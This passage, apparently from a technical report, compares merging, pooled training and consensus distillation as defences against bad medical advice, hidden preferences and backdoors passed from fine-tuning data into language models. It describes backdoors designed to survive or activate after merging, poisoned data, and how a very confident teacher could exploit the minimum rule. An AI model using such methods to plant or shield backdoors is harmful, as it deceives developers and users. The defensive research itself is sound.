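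TIES merging came a year later and helps when the models' changes conflict. It first sets each model's smallest changes to zero. For every weight, it then adds up the positive and negative changes separately, picks the sign with the larger total, and averages only the changes with that sign.

TIES merging works poorly as a vote between sources. Suppose four sources change one weight by +0.9, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.1, and TIES removes none of these changes as too small. A plain average gives +0.125. TIES keeps the positive sign because the positive total of 0.9 exceeds the negative total of 0.4, so the merged change is +0.9 even though three of the four sources disagree with its sign. A change that only one source makes also keeps its full size, because TIES leaves zeros out of the average. The developer can shrink the merged changes afterwards, but that shrinks the benefit too. The plain average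 is probably safer if the main concern is a single bad source.

### Merging as a defence against backdoors

Merging should have a clear advantage over pooled training when a behaviour appears only in response to a trigger. The teachers trained on clean sources, whose data never included the trigger, still respond normally to it, and this carries over to the merged model.

Suppose that on prompts with the trigger, one teacher gives a harmful answer with probability 0.99 and three others do so with probability 0.001. The log-odds, which are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are 4.60 for the first and −6.91 for the others. If each answer is a single choice between harmful and normal, averaging the logits averages the log-odds:

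(4.60 − 3 × 6.91)/4 = −4.03,

which corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. The pooled model could give the harmful answer nearly every time. With only one clean teacher, however, the merged model would still do so 24% of the time, so merging two sources is much weaker protection than merging four.

*Merge Hijacking* (2025) lists merging with clean models among the preventive defences against backdoors and credits it to Arora and colleagues (2024). But Chen and colleagues designed a backdoor with merging in mind, and they report that it worked with a range of models and merging methods.

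The backdoor in this study stays dormant in the contributed model and becomes active only after merging. Testing each model on its own would not reveal it, so the developer has to test the merged model as well. The attacker controlled the whole fine-tuning process and could choose the weights of the contributed model. A supplier who provides only data has much less control, because the developer trains the source teachers itself.

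Poisoned data alone can still be enough to put a backdoor in a merged model. In the attack that Zhu and colleagues consider, one party poisons the training data of a single image model, and the backdoor survives merging. Earlier defences tried to subtract the part of the weight change responsible for the backdoor, but this also tends to reduce accuracy on clean images because the backdoor is difficult to separate from the weights that the normal task needs.

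The researchers instead train an additional model to resist disturbances that resemble a backdoor, and blend its weight change with that of the merged model:

θ′ = θ₀ + (1 − α) Δ_merged + α Δ_defence.

The developer doesn't need to know the trigger or which model is bad, but does need some of its own data to train the additional model. Zhu and colleagues report strong suppression of backdoors with both adapters and full fine-tuning. This is promising, though a language model, unlike an image classifier, doesn't choose from a fixed set of labels.

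### Pooled and merged models compared

Narang and colleagues tested pooling and merging on the same sources, including the sets of four in which one, two or three taught bad medical advice. For the pooled models, they matched the share of bad medical examples to the share of bad sources.

The table shows how many of 80 answers were bad. The columns of means are predictions calculated from the individual teachers' scores. These predictions are only rough because they treat each answer as a single choice between bad and not bad.

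| Bad : sound sources | Arithmetic mean of teachers | Pooled model | Geometric mean of teachers | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 12.3 | 17 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 2 : 2 | 23.3 | 19 | 15.5 | 19 |
| 3 : 1 | 33.0 | 34 | 26.6 | 29 |

The predictions fit fairly well, given that the test used only 16 different medical questions with five answers to each. With one bad source in four, the pooled model gave 17 bad answers out of 80 (95% interval 9% to 36%) and the merged model gave 5 (0% to 14%), so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. The two methods tied at 19 bad answers when two of the four sources were bad, and both gave a lot of bad advice when three were bad.

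Pooled training and weight merging both kept the improvement in identifying intents. The merged model identified 314 of 360 intents correctly in all three mixtures, and the pooled models identified 306 to 311, compared with 237 for the base model. On questions about a wide range of subjects, each pooled or merged model gave between 12 and 34 misaligned answers out of 320, so the harm extended beyond medicine.

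In another experiment, merging did worse than pooling. Five of the six sources contained bad medical advice, and all six taught the closing joke. Each source had its own 1,762 examples, about 30% of which taught the joke. The figures below are out of 320 answers, and jokes are counted only in the medical answers.

| Model | Bad medical answers | Misaligned answers on other subjects | Answers ending in a joke |
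|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Pooled model | 28 | 8 | 280 |
| Merged model | 43 | 19 | 268 |

The support margin held, since six sources taught the joke and five taught the bad advice, but the difference was too small to help either average. Unequal training may explain why merging did worse than pooled training. The recipe required at least 200 steps of 60 examples, so each source teacher made nearly seven passes over its own data, while the pooled model made only three over the combined data. The teachers trained on bad advice may therefore have learned it more thoroughly before merging.

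The tests with visible prefixes and animal preferences had only two sources each, so averaging could do little to dilute what only one source taught. Pooling and merging both kept the joke in these tests, but they also kept more of the prefixes and preferences than a student trained on what the source teachers agreed on did.

Merging is good enough when a developer has about four or more sources and can be fairly confident that no more than one of them teaches any given unwanted behaviour. With one bad source in four, the merged model gave no more bad medical answers than the worst of the three sound teachers. Once the source teachers are trained, merging them needs no further training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than a single model. A plain average seems preferable to pooled training in that situation, especially if a source might contain a backdoor.

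Merging is not enough when several sources teach the same harmful behaviour. When half the sources were bad, nearly a quarter of the merged model's medical answers were bad, too many for any developer to release it as a source of medical advice. In the same three mixtures, a rule that kept only the changes shared by all four teachers produced three or four bad answers out of 80, however many of the sources were bad.

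## Keeping only what the sources agree on, token by token

Averaging weakens a habit that only one source teaches but doesn't remove it, because the calculation doesn't require the other sources to support it. In July 2026, Narang and colleagues proposed Multi-Source Consensus Distillation, which adds this requirement. The developer keeps the sources' prompts but discards their answers, then trains the final model on new answers built from what the source teachers agree on.

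### Teachers, new answers and a fresh student

The developer begins with one source teacher per dataset, all fine-tuned from the same base model.

The teachers then jointly write a new answer to each training prompt. Software gives them all the same prompt and partial answer, and collects the probability each one assigns to every next token. A consensus rule combines these into a single distribution. The software draws one token from it, adds the token to the partial answer, and repeats until the answer ends. At the start of an answer, the Eagle teacher gives "Eagle:" a probability near 1, but the Topaz teacher gives it almost none, so the software rarely draws it under a rule that requires agreement. At the end of the answer, both teachers give "Joke:" a high probability, so the rule keeps it.

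Finally, the developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model, called the student, on the new answers. The developer could instead let the teachers answer users directly through the rule, but that would require running every teacher for each token, whereas the student runs only once per token.

The student starts from the base model because the source teachers' weights contain the unwanted behaviours. Training a teacher further on the consensus answers would remove only the behaviours those answers contradict. The Eagle teacher would probably lose its prefix, since thousands of new answers would open without it, but a backdoor could survive if none of the prompts contained its trigger. A student trained from the base model should mostly keep that model's behaviour in anything the new answers don't teach.

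It may also matter that the student learns from written answers rather than from the full probabilities behind them. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods, using teachers with a backdoor that made them refuse almost every request containing a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' written answers to ordinary prompts refused at most 3% of triggered requests. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on the same prompts refused between 19% and 85.5%. Both methods passed on useful knowledge equally well. When the teachers had instead trained on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, the students' average score rose by 4.8 percentage points with either method.

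That experiment used no consensus rule, and the researchers did not design the prompts to activate the backdoor. In Narang and colleagues' method, a poisoned source's prompts, including their triggers, stay in the training set, so protection depends on the consensus rule producing normal answers to those prompts.

### The minimum rule and the base-relative minimum

Let pᵢ(v) be the probability that source teacher i gives to token v in the current context, and p₀(v) the probability that the base model gives it. The minimum rule assigns each token the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, then rescales so that the results add up to 1:

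p_min(v) = minᵢ pᵢ(v) / Z, where Z = Σ_u minᵢ pᵢ(u).

The formula comes from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, in which Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) split a dataset in two, trained a model on each half, and combined the models in this way. If a protected text is in only one half, the model trained on the other half is very unlikely to reproduce it, so the minimum of the two models' probabilities for that text is tiny. Narang and colleagues apply the formula to one token at a time, rather than to whole outputs as Vyas and colleagues did.

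The base-relative minimum looks at how the teachers have changed from the base model. It first gives each token a score:

s(v) = minᵢ pᵢ(v) if every teacher gives v a higher probability than the base does,

s(v) = maxᵢ pᵢ(v) if every teacher gives v a lower probability than the base does,

s(v) = p₀(v) otherwise.

If all the teachers raise a token's probability, the rule keeps the smallest rise, and if all lower it, the rule keeps the smallest fall. If some raise it and others lower it, the token keeps its base score. The rule then divides the scores by their sum.

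Narang and colleagues give two examples with a vocabulary of three tokens, one favouring each rule. In this one, both teachers have learned to prefer token a, and they disagree about the others:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Teacher 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Teacher 2 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Minimum rule | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base-relative minimum | 0.297 | 0.234 | 0.469 |

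The lowest values are 0.38, 0 and 0, so after rescaling the minimum rule always chooses a. The base-relative rule also scores a at 0.38, but it restores b to 0.30 and c to 0.60. These scores add up to 1.28, so rescaling leaves a with less than a third of the probability. If a is the benefit, the minimum rule is clearly better here.

In the other example, the teachers disagree about everything:

| | a | b | c |
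|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Teacher 1 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Teacher 2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Minimum rule | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Base-relative minimum | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Teacher 1 has learned a strong habit of choosing token b, which teacher 2 does not share. The base-relative rule removes the habit by returning exactly to the base model's probabilities. The minimum rule cuts the probability of token b from 0.92 to 0.38, which is still higher than in the base model. It also raises the probability of token a to 0.38, although neither teacher nor the base model put it above 0.15.

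### How rescaling enlarges small probabilities

The odd result for token a comes from dividing by a small Z. For two teachers, the lower of two numbers x and y equals ½(x + y − |x − y|), and summing this over the vocabulary gives

Z = 1 − ½ Σ |p₁(v) − p₂(v)|.

The subtracted part is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Vyas and colleagues point out that the rule can therefore raise a probability to at most 1/(1 − distance) times what either model gave it. In the second example the distance is 0.87, so Z is 0.13 and rescaling multiplies the lowest values by about 7.7.

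This multiplication can undo much of the protection. In the earlier brand example, one of four teachers gives the brand name a probability of 0.80, while the others and the base model give it 0.02. The lowest value is therefore 0.02. But the promoting teacher has also cut the total for all other tokens from 0.98 to 0.20, so those tokens keep only 0.20 between them. After rescaling, the brand name has 0.02/0.22, or 0.091. The table compares this with the averages from before:

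| Rule | Four teachers, one at 0.80 | Ten teachers, one at 0.80 | Four teachers, one at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.215 | 0.098 | 0.263 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0.071 | 0.033 | 0.146 |
| Minimum rule | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.667 |
| Base-relative minimum | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

In this case the minimum rule does worse than the geometric mean, and adding sound teachers doesn't help it. If the promoting teacher is nearly certain of the brand name, the minimum rule chooses it two times out of three. A single source can do this because a very confident teacher gives every alternative a very low probability, and the probabilities that remain are then scaled up.

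The base-relative rule avoids the problem here because its score for a token always lies between the base model's probability and that of any one teacher. Choose a teacher j that is sound, and let dⱼ be its total variation distance from the base model. The scores then add up to at least 1 − dⱼ, so for any set U of harmful tokens the rule's probability is at most

Σ max[p₀(v), pⱼ(v)] / (1 − dⱼ), with the sum over the tokens v in U.

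This limit doesn't depend on the other teachers, so they can't raise the probability above it, however much probability they assign to the token. One sound teacher is enough at that position if it has stayed fairly close to the base model.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proves a similar result for medians. If most distributions in a group are safe, the probability that their rescaled median produces something unsafe is at most the safe distributions' combined risk divided by their overlap. As Narang and colleagues note, with two teachers the base-relative minimum is the rescaled median of the teachers and the base model, so the base model and one safe teacher make up the safe majority.

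Both results assume that the base model is sound. Suppose it gives a piece of unsafe advice a probability of 0.30, and the developer buys data partly to correct this. Three teachers learn to give the advice a probability of 0.01, but a fourth raises it to 0.40. Because the teachers moved the probability in different directions, the base-relative rule returns it to 0.30 and the correction is lost. The minimum rule would have given 0.01/0.61, or less than 2%. Before relying on the base model as a fallback, a developer should check how often it shows the behaviours that matter.

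Rescaling can enlarge small probabilities even when the base model is sound. At the start of an answer, the Eagle and Topaz teachers have both moved far from the base model's ordinary openings. Suppose each gives those openings a total probability of 2% and gives the other's prefix 1 in 100,000, as the base model does. Under either rule, the combined probabilities then add up to about 0.02, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives each prefix a probability of about 1 in 2,000. That is harmless, but if longer training cut the ordinary openings to 0.01%, each prefix would appear in about 8% of answers. Training the teachers too thoroughly can therefore weaken the protection.

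#### Drift over a whole answer

Small increases in probability can also build up from token to token. Under the minimum rule, the probability of a complete answer can be as high as any one teacher's probability for it divided by the product of the Z values at each token. If Z is 0.9 at each of 100 tokens, the limit for a harmful answer is about 38,000 times that teacher's probability, even though each step looks safe.

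In *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) saw this kind of drift with a different token-level rule, the geometric mean. They combined two code-writing models that had each memorised different training examples. In one example in the paper, the combined output became steadily more typical of one model, which suggests that it was reproducing text that model had memorised. Their own method gives less weight to whichever model has dominated the answer so far, and it reduced copying more than 25-fold.

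Narang and colleagues' rules make no such adjustment. This could matter for medical advice, because once the partial answer contains a few harmful words, even a sound teacher may assign a fairly high probability to a harmful continuation.

Rescaling can also preserve a useful behaviour. In a pilot with eight teachers, each with its own prefix, Narang and colleagues expected the minimum rule to lose the joke, because a single teacher that gave it a low probability would pull the minimum down. But the rule kept the joke in 117 of 128 answers and produced no prefixes. The teachers that gave the joke a low probability had spread the rest over many tokens instead of concentrating it on ending the answer, so the joke still had the highest minimum probability, which rescaling then raised.

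### Prefixes and animal preferences

For the visible prefixes, Narang and colleagues used the minimum rule to write one answer to each of 2,000 prompts, then trained the student on all the answers. The student ended 301 of 320 test answers (94.1%) with a joke and never started one with "Eagle:" or "Topaz:". The teachers answering directly through the rule produced 305 jokes and no prefixes. With no prefixes in 320 answers, the true rate of prefixes is probably below 1%.

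The hidden preferences are a harder test, because the new answers could pass them on without mentioning either animal. The researchers used the base-relative rule and trained the student on all 4,416 new answers. The student kept the joke in 86.17% of answers. Its excess preference, the total rise above the base model's rates for the two animals, was 0.55 percentage points. The rule itself kept the joke in 88.30% of answers and had an excess preference of 1.56 percentage points.

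The student named pandas in 103 of 2,000 answers, compared with 92 for the base model, a difference of 0.55 percentage points. It named eagles in 352 of 1,800, compared with 357 for the base model. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. A plausible explanation for the lack of a clear effect is that each teacher's number lists carry a different hidden signal, and the rule discards most of what they don't share. But each source taught a different animal, so the experiment could not have revealed a preference common to both.

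### Intents and medical advice

The medical experiment allows a direct comparison of the two rules. The researchers ran both on the same sets of four teachers, without telling either rule which teachers were sound:

| Bad : sound teachers | Rule | Bad medical answers, of 80 | Intents correct, of 360 | Intent and all details correct, of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | Minimum | 8 | 312 | 223 |
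| | Base-relative | 3 | 312 | 215 |
| 2 : 2 | Minimum | 13 | 316 | 226 |
| | Base-relative | 4 | 312 | 213 |
| 3 : 1 | Minimum | 13 | 316 | 231 |
| | Base-relative | 3 | 313 | 214 |

The base model gave one bad answer, and the base-relative rule gave only a few more at every ratio of bad to good teachers. With three bad teachers out of four, its rate of bad answers was 32.5 percentage points lower than the merged model's (95% interval 18.75 to 47.5). Its accuracy on intents stayed near 87%. The minimum rule also kept the skill, but it gave two to four times as many bad answers as the base-relative rule. With one bad teacher in four, the minimum rule gave slightly more bad answers than plain merging, which gave five.

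The brand example suggests why. A sound teacher gives many harmful words a small probability, since a sentence that begins "You should" can continue in many ways. When a harmful teacher is confident, the minimum rule raises the probabilities of the few continuations that the two teachers share. In such cases the base-relative rule returns to the base model, which rarely gives bad medical advice.

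The last column of the table shows how the fallback reduces accuracy. The MASSIVE task also involves identifying details of the request, such as the time of an alarm. The base model got the intent and every detail right in only 107 cases, so both rules preserved most of what the teachers had learned. But at every ratio, the base-relative rule got 8 to 17 fewer requests fully right than the minimum rule. The teachers seem to agree less about details than about intents, and each disagreement brings back some of the base model's weaker performance.

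Training students on the base-relative answers changed little. The students gave 4, 3 and 2 bad medical answers at the three ratios and identified 311, 315 and 312 intents. When asked how to improve one's health quickly, one harmful teacher advised severe calorie restriction instead of exercise, and all five of its answers to that question were bad. The student trained with consensus recommended a balanced diet, exercise and sleep, and none of its five answers was bad. On unrelated subjects, the students gave 3, 3 and 6 misaligned answers out of 320.

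These results come from one student per ratio and the same 16 medical questions as before. With one bad teacher in four, the judge could not classify one of the base-relative rule's answers, so the test missed the researchers' preset standard of no unclassifiable answers. Counting that answer as bad would raise the number of bad answers from three to four.

### When the student did worse than the rule

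Distillation worked less well in the experiment with six sources, five of them with bad medical advice. It is a somewhat more realistic test, because no two teachers learned from the same file. All figures are out of 320:

| | Bad medical answers | Medical answers ending in a joke | Misaligned answers on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Minimum rule | 22 | 257 | 5 |
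| Base-relative minimum | 5 | 251 | 2 |
| Student of the base-relative rule | 12 | 203 | 1 |

The student gave 12 bad medical answers, compared with 5 from the rule that generated its training data. This gap might be due to chance, but the fall in jokes from 251 to 203 is probably too large to be. The student also did well on the unrelated questions, so a developer who checked only for broad misalignment would have missed both the worse medical advice and the drop in jokes.

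The student model gave fewer than half as many bad medical answers as the pooled or the merged model. Narang and colleagues caution that distillation may not explain the whole difference, because the software and the versions of the models and judge were not fully matched.

In the same experiment, the base-relative rule also removed some of the wanted joking. It produced a joke on 125 of 160 general requests, compared with 153 for the minimum rule and 157 for the merged model. The minimum rule may be the better choice if keeping the jokes matters more than removing the last few bad answers. For medical advice, most developers would presumably choose the base-relative rule.

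### A test with prompts instead of training

Narang and colleagues also tried both rules on larger models that they could reach only through a company's API. They trained no student, so this tests only the consensus rules. Each "source" was the same model with a different system prompt, one expressing a mild liking for pandas and the other for eagles. When testing for the joke, they also told both sources to end with a joke.

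The interfaces return a short list of likely next tokens instead of the full distribution. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct returns five, and the newer Kimi K2.6 returns up to twenty. If the two sources' lists share no tokens, the minimum rule has none to choose from and abstains, meaning it gives no answer. The base-relative rule can also use a token that the base model shares with one source, so it abstains less often.

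| Model | Rule | Completed answers with a joke | Excess animal preference | Abstentions on animal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | Minimum | 79 of 79 | 1.4 points | 61 of 200 |
| | Base-relative | 76 of 80 | 2.3 points | 20 of 200 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Minimum | 68 of 68 | 5.1 points | 44 of 200 |
| | Base-relative | 80 of 80 | 1.5 points | 1 of 200 |

Without a rule, the excess preference was 64 to 75 points on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and 34 to 41 on Kimi K2.6, so both rules removed nearly all of it. But the unprompted models almost never name either animal, so a rule could pass this test just by avoiding both. The fine-tuned models were a better test because their base model already names eagles fairly often.

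With a stronger wording of the preference, the two prompted versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct put almost all their probability on different animals, and the minimum rule abstained on three-quarters of the questions. The researchers weakened the wording until the rule abstained much less. Real sources may well teach their habits more strongly than the weakened wording did.

### The cost of training and generation

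The method needs one training run per source, a stage in which the teachers write new answers, and one more run for the student. In the medical experiment, the four teachers trained for 540 steps each and the student for 200, or 2,360 steps in total. The pooled model trained for 1,079 steps of the same size, so the consensus method needed a little over twice as much training.

Writing the answers takes additional computation. The minimum rule runs every teacher for each new token, and the base-relative rule also runs the base model, so four sources require five models. The developer can reduce this computation by generating fewer answers. The medical students each learned from 4,096 answers, although the original data contained 8,171 different prompts.

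A developer who has already trained source teachers to test the data only has to run the writing stage and train the student. The teachers must also share a vocabulary, and the developer needs access to their probabilities. Both requirements are easy to meet if the developer fine-tuned all the teachers from one open model.

### Sources that resemble one another

The sources in these experiments are unusually alike. The medical teachers in each group differ only in random seed, and one model wrote all the data with visible prefixes. Two of those datasets share 681 of their 1,000 prompts. Similar sources produce teachers that overlap more and need less rescaling. With real vendors, whose answers differ in length, tone and layout, both rules would probably lose more of the benefit.

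If one model with a hidden preference generated all the vendors' data, a consensus rule would keep that preference along with the benefit. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* addresses exactly this case. Its method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the base model separately on several datasets from one generator and compares the resulting weight changes. If Δ̄ is the average change and S is the matrix that describes how the changes vary between datasets, the method looks along the direction

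S⁻¹Δ̄.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks directions in which the datasets differ a lot and leaves those in which they all agree. The method assumes that tasks vary in how much they use each skill, while the generator's hidden trait appears in all the datasets in much the same way. In tests with animal preferences, removing the resulting direction suppressed the preference and hardly affected performance on the tasks.

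STIFLE therefore treats agreement between datasets as a sign of a hidden trait, while Narang and colleagues treat it as a sign of the benefit. Both can be right, because STIFLE assumes one generator and many tasks, while Narang and colleagues' consensus method assumes one task and many independent suppliers. A developer who doesn't know how the vendors produced their data can't tell which assumption holds, so it helps to ask them which model they used.

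### Attackers who know the rule, and poison that needs mixing

Narang and colleagues did not test sources that adapt their data to a known consensus rule. As the brand example shows, a source could attack the minimum rule by training its teacher to be extremely confident, so that rescaling enlarges any small probability the other teachers give to the same words. The base-relative rule resists this attack if the base model and at least one nearby teacher are sound. But under both rules, a single source can block the beneficial behaviour by teaching its model to avoid it, unless the developer requires only some of the sources to agree.

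The experiments also cover only supervised fine-tuning. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of example answers. Nobody has shown how to apply the method when the scores come from several sources with different flaws.

Consensus is also untested against poison that acts only after mixing, like the lists behind the German backdoor of Clarke and colleagues. It might help, because the student never sees the original poisoned lists and the rule should discard much of the hidden signal that only one teacher has learned. However, the new training set still contains the poisoned source's prompts with the name Michael, alongside similar prompts without it. If even a faint German signal survived in the answers to the prompts with the name, the student could learn from this contrast to connect the name with German. The finished student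 therefore needs the same tests with each source's distinctive features as a pooled model does.

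## Choosing how many sources must agree and what counts as agreement

A unanimous rule lets any one source block the benefit, so a developer may prefer to require only some of the sources to agree. The developer also has to decide what the sources must agree on, which could be the next token, the meaning of the next few words or the whole answer.

### Requiring a quorum

A quorum is the number of sources that must support a behaviour for it to survive. Narang and colleagues apply it one token at a time. With m source teachers and a quorum of q, each token gets the q-th largest of the probabilities the teachers assign it:

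p_q(v) = [q-th largest of p₁(v), …, p_m(v)] / Z,

where Z makes the results add up to 1. Setting q = m gives the minimum rule, and with q = 1 a single teacher is enough. The quorum has to exceed the number of sources that teach any one cost, but not the number that teach the benefit:

max |S_c| < q ≤ |S_b|.

Such a q exists whenever the support margin holds. Of the four vendors described earlier, three taught the model to sort customer requests and at most two taught any one unwanted behaviour, so q must be 3.

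To test the idea, Narang and colleagues built four sources, each with a different prefix, and deleted the closing joke from all 1,000 answers in one of them. The minimum rule then produced no jokes in 128 answers, while a quorum of three produced 104 jokes. Neither rule produced a prefix. A student trained on 4,000 of the quorum's answers did slightly better, with 115 jokes and no prefixes.

The fourth teacher had learned to stop where the others tell a joke, unlike the teachers in the earlier pilot with eight prefixes. It presumably put nearly all its probability on ending the answer, which would effectively veto the joke.

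#### When bad sources reach the quorum

A lower threshold can also let harmful behaviour through. The table compares the two rules on the medical sources and on the earlier brand example, in which each bad teacher gives the brand name a probability of 0.80 and each sound teacher gives it 0.02.

| Bad sources, of four | Brand name, minimum rule | Brand name, q = 3 | Bad medical answers of 80, minimum rule | Bad medical answers of 80, q = 3 |
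|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.020 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 0.800 | 13 | 36 |

The brand figures follow from the formula. With one bad teacher, the third-largest values are 0.02 for the brand name and 0.98 for everything else. These add up to 1, so rescaling changes nothing. A second bad teacher cuts the value for everything else to 0.20, so rescaling raises the brand name to 0.02/0.22, or about 0.09. Three bad teachers are enough to form a quorum for the brand name.

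The medical results follow a similar pattern. With one bad source, the quorum did better than unanimity, probably because one very confident teacher could no longer push down all the alternatives, although chance may explain part of the gap. With three bad sources, the quorum gave nearly as much bad advice as the harmful teachers. Going from one bad source to three also raised the number of misaligned answers on a broad set of questions from 3 to 41 out of 320. Accuracy on intents hardly changed.

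With two bad sources, q satisfies the condition above, yet 13 of 80 answers were bad. The condition is only a guide, because rescaling can still raise the probability of tokens to which the sound teachers give low probability. Narang and colleagues also define a base-relative quorum, which changes a token's probability only if q teachers have moved it in the same direction from the base model. In the brand example, this rule would leave the name's probability at 0.02 with two bad teachers but would still raise it to 0.80 with three. Their medical test used the plain quorum.

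#### Setting the threshold

A behaviour that fewer than q of the m sources support should not survive, so the developer can tolerate q − 1 sources that share a bad habit. A useful skill should survive if up to m − q sources omit it or teach their models to avoid it. These two allowances add up to m − 1, so raising one lowers the other. With ten sources, lowering q from 8 to 6 raises the number that can lack the skill from two to four, but reduces the number that can share a bad habit from seven to five.

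The developer can estimate |S_b| by counting how many source teachers outperform the base model on the skill. The developer can't count the sources that teach a habit nobody has noticed, so it seems sensible to choose the highest q that keeps the skill. Narang and colleagues recommend unanimity when every source is meant to teach the same thing. If the data covers several skills, the developer should count the sources that teach each one separately, because a quorum chosen for a skill that many sources teach could remove one that fewer sources teach.

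### Agreement in different words

A quorum still compares exact tokens, so it can miss a skill that sources express differently. Narang and colleagues trained one teacher to introduce its closing joke with "Joke:" and another to use "Humor:". Under the minimum rule, only 5 of 128 answers contained either marker.

Their remedy, semantic smoothing, adjusts each teacher's probabilities before the rule combines them. At every token, each teacher writes four possible continuations of up to six tokens. An embedding model then measures how similar each one is to those of the other teachers. If a continuation is similar enough to another teacher's, the other's first token gains probability:

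p̃ᵢ(v) = [pᵢ(v) + λDᵢ(v)] / [1 + λ Σ_u Dᵢ(u)].

Here Dᵢ(v) is the total support from matching continuations that begin with token v, and λ sets the weight of that support. Each of teacher i's own continuations contributes its typical probability per token, divided among its matches.

Suppose the first teacher gives "Joke" a probability of 0.98 and "Humor" almost none, and each of its four continuations has a typical probability per token of 0.6. If all four match continuations that begin with "Humor", the total support for "Humor" is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. Narang and colleagues used λ = 0.5, so "Humor" gains 1.2. Dividing by the new total of 2.2 gives "Joke" about 0.45 and "Humor" about 0.55. The same calculation for the other teacher gives the reverse, so the minimum rule chooses each marker about half the time.

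With smoothing, the minimum rule produced a marker in 111 of 128 answers ("Joke:" in 53 and "Humor:" in 58) and no prefixes. The base-relative rule produced a marker in 77. Three student models, trained on the smoothed minimum rule's answers with different random seeds, each produced a marker in 110 answers and no prefixes.

However, the software made the test easier by shortening some continuations before comparing them. If a continuation began with a label and a colon, the software kept only the label, so the embedding model compared the word "joke" with the word "humor" instead of comparing two different jokes. The researchers compared smoothing that included this step with no smoothing, so the result doesn't show how much the step contributed. It probably helped a lot, since a joke about a banana and a remark about moonlight have little meaning in common.

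Most useful skills have no label to compare. Two good summaries of a report may start from different facts, so the developer would have to decide how similar they must be to count as agreement. If the standard is too loose, sources could also appear to agree on unwanted behaviour. For example, vitamin advertisements from two rival vendors might together look like support for recommending vitamins.

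Smoothing is also slow. At every step, each teacher generates four continuations of six tokens, or 24 extra tokens, so two teachers writing a 200-token answer may generate 9,600 extra tokens. The developer needs this extra computation only while generating the training data.

### Agreement on whole answers

The developer can instead compare complete answers. In consensus sampling, Kalai and colleagues pick one of k models at random and let it write an answer y. They then look up how likely each of the k models was to write exactly that answer. With the probabilities sorted from lowest to highest as p₍₁₎(y), …, p₍ₖ₎(y), the procedure accepts the answer with probability

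a(y) = [(p₍₁₎(y) + … + p₍ₛ₎(y)) / s] / [(p₍₁₎(y) + … + p₍ₖ₎(y)) / k],

where s is the number of models the developer assumes to be safe. If the procedure rejects an answer, it tries again, up to R times in all, and then abstains.

A complete answer has a tiny probability under any model, so only the ratios matter. In this example with four teachers, the probabilities are in units of one in ten billion:

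| Answer | Three sound teachers | Bad teacher | Accepted if s = 1 | Accepted if s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 1, 2 and 4 | 0.001 | 0.06% | 57% |
| Harmful | 0.0001 each | 1 | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Both settings almost always reject the harmful answer. But with s = 1, the bad teacher can also block the useful answer by giving it a very low probability.

#### The guarantee

The proof of safety is short. In any one round, the chance of proposing y is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by a(y) leaves the average of the s lowest, which cannot exceed the average over any s models, including s safe ones. Adding up over all unsafe answers and R rounds gives

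P(unsafe answer) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

The developer doesn't need to know which models are safe or what an unsafe answer looks like. To get a backdoor through, an attacker would have to plant it in more than k − s of the k models. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the method justifies assuming that s of the models are safe.

The bound is useful only if the safe models almost never misbehave. The three sound medical teachers gave 10 bad answers out of 240, or about 4%. With the 20 rounds that Narang and colleagues allowed, the guaranteed limit is 83%, which would reassure nobody. The measured results were much better than that, but they depended heavily on s:

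| Bad : sound sources | s | Medical answers returned, of 80 | Bad medical answers | Intent requests answered, of 360 | Intents correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 326 | 289 |
| 2 : 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 321 | 281 |
| 3 : 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 325 | 287 |
| 1 : 3 | 3 | 78 | 1 | 360 | 314 |

With s = 1, the procedure avoided bad advice by giving almost no advice. With s = 3, it worked very well, but that result depended on three of the four sources being sound, as they were in that test. If two sources were bad, a developer who set s to 3 would be treating a harmful source as safe.

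The procedure answered most of the intent requests even with s = 1, probably because those answers are short and follow a fixed format. When models write freely, even safe ones may give each other's answers very low probabilities. Kalai and colleagues prove a limit on the chance of abstaining only when most of the models are safe and their distributions overlap. With three models, two of which are safe and overlap by 20%, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, or about 12% for 20 rounds. But Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between ordinary language models may shrink exponentially as answers get longer.

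A single disagreement between sources can make consensus sampling abstain. With the sources that used visible prefixes, it abstained on all 64 requests because every answer opened with a prefix that the other teacher would almost never write. A token-level rule could drop the prefix and keep the rest of the answer.

Kalai and colleagues had better results in a test with images. One of three sources embedded an invisible credit card number in its pictures. With four rounds, the procedure returned an ordinary picture for all 30 prompts. But the two ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely. Vendors with separate data would overlap less, and a developer wants them to be separate so that they don't share faults.

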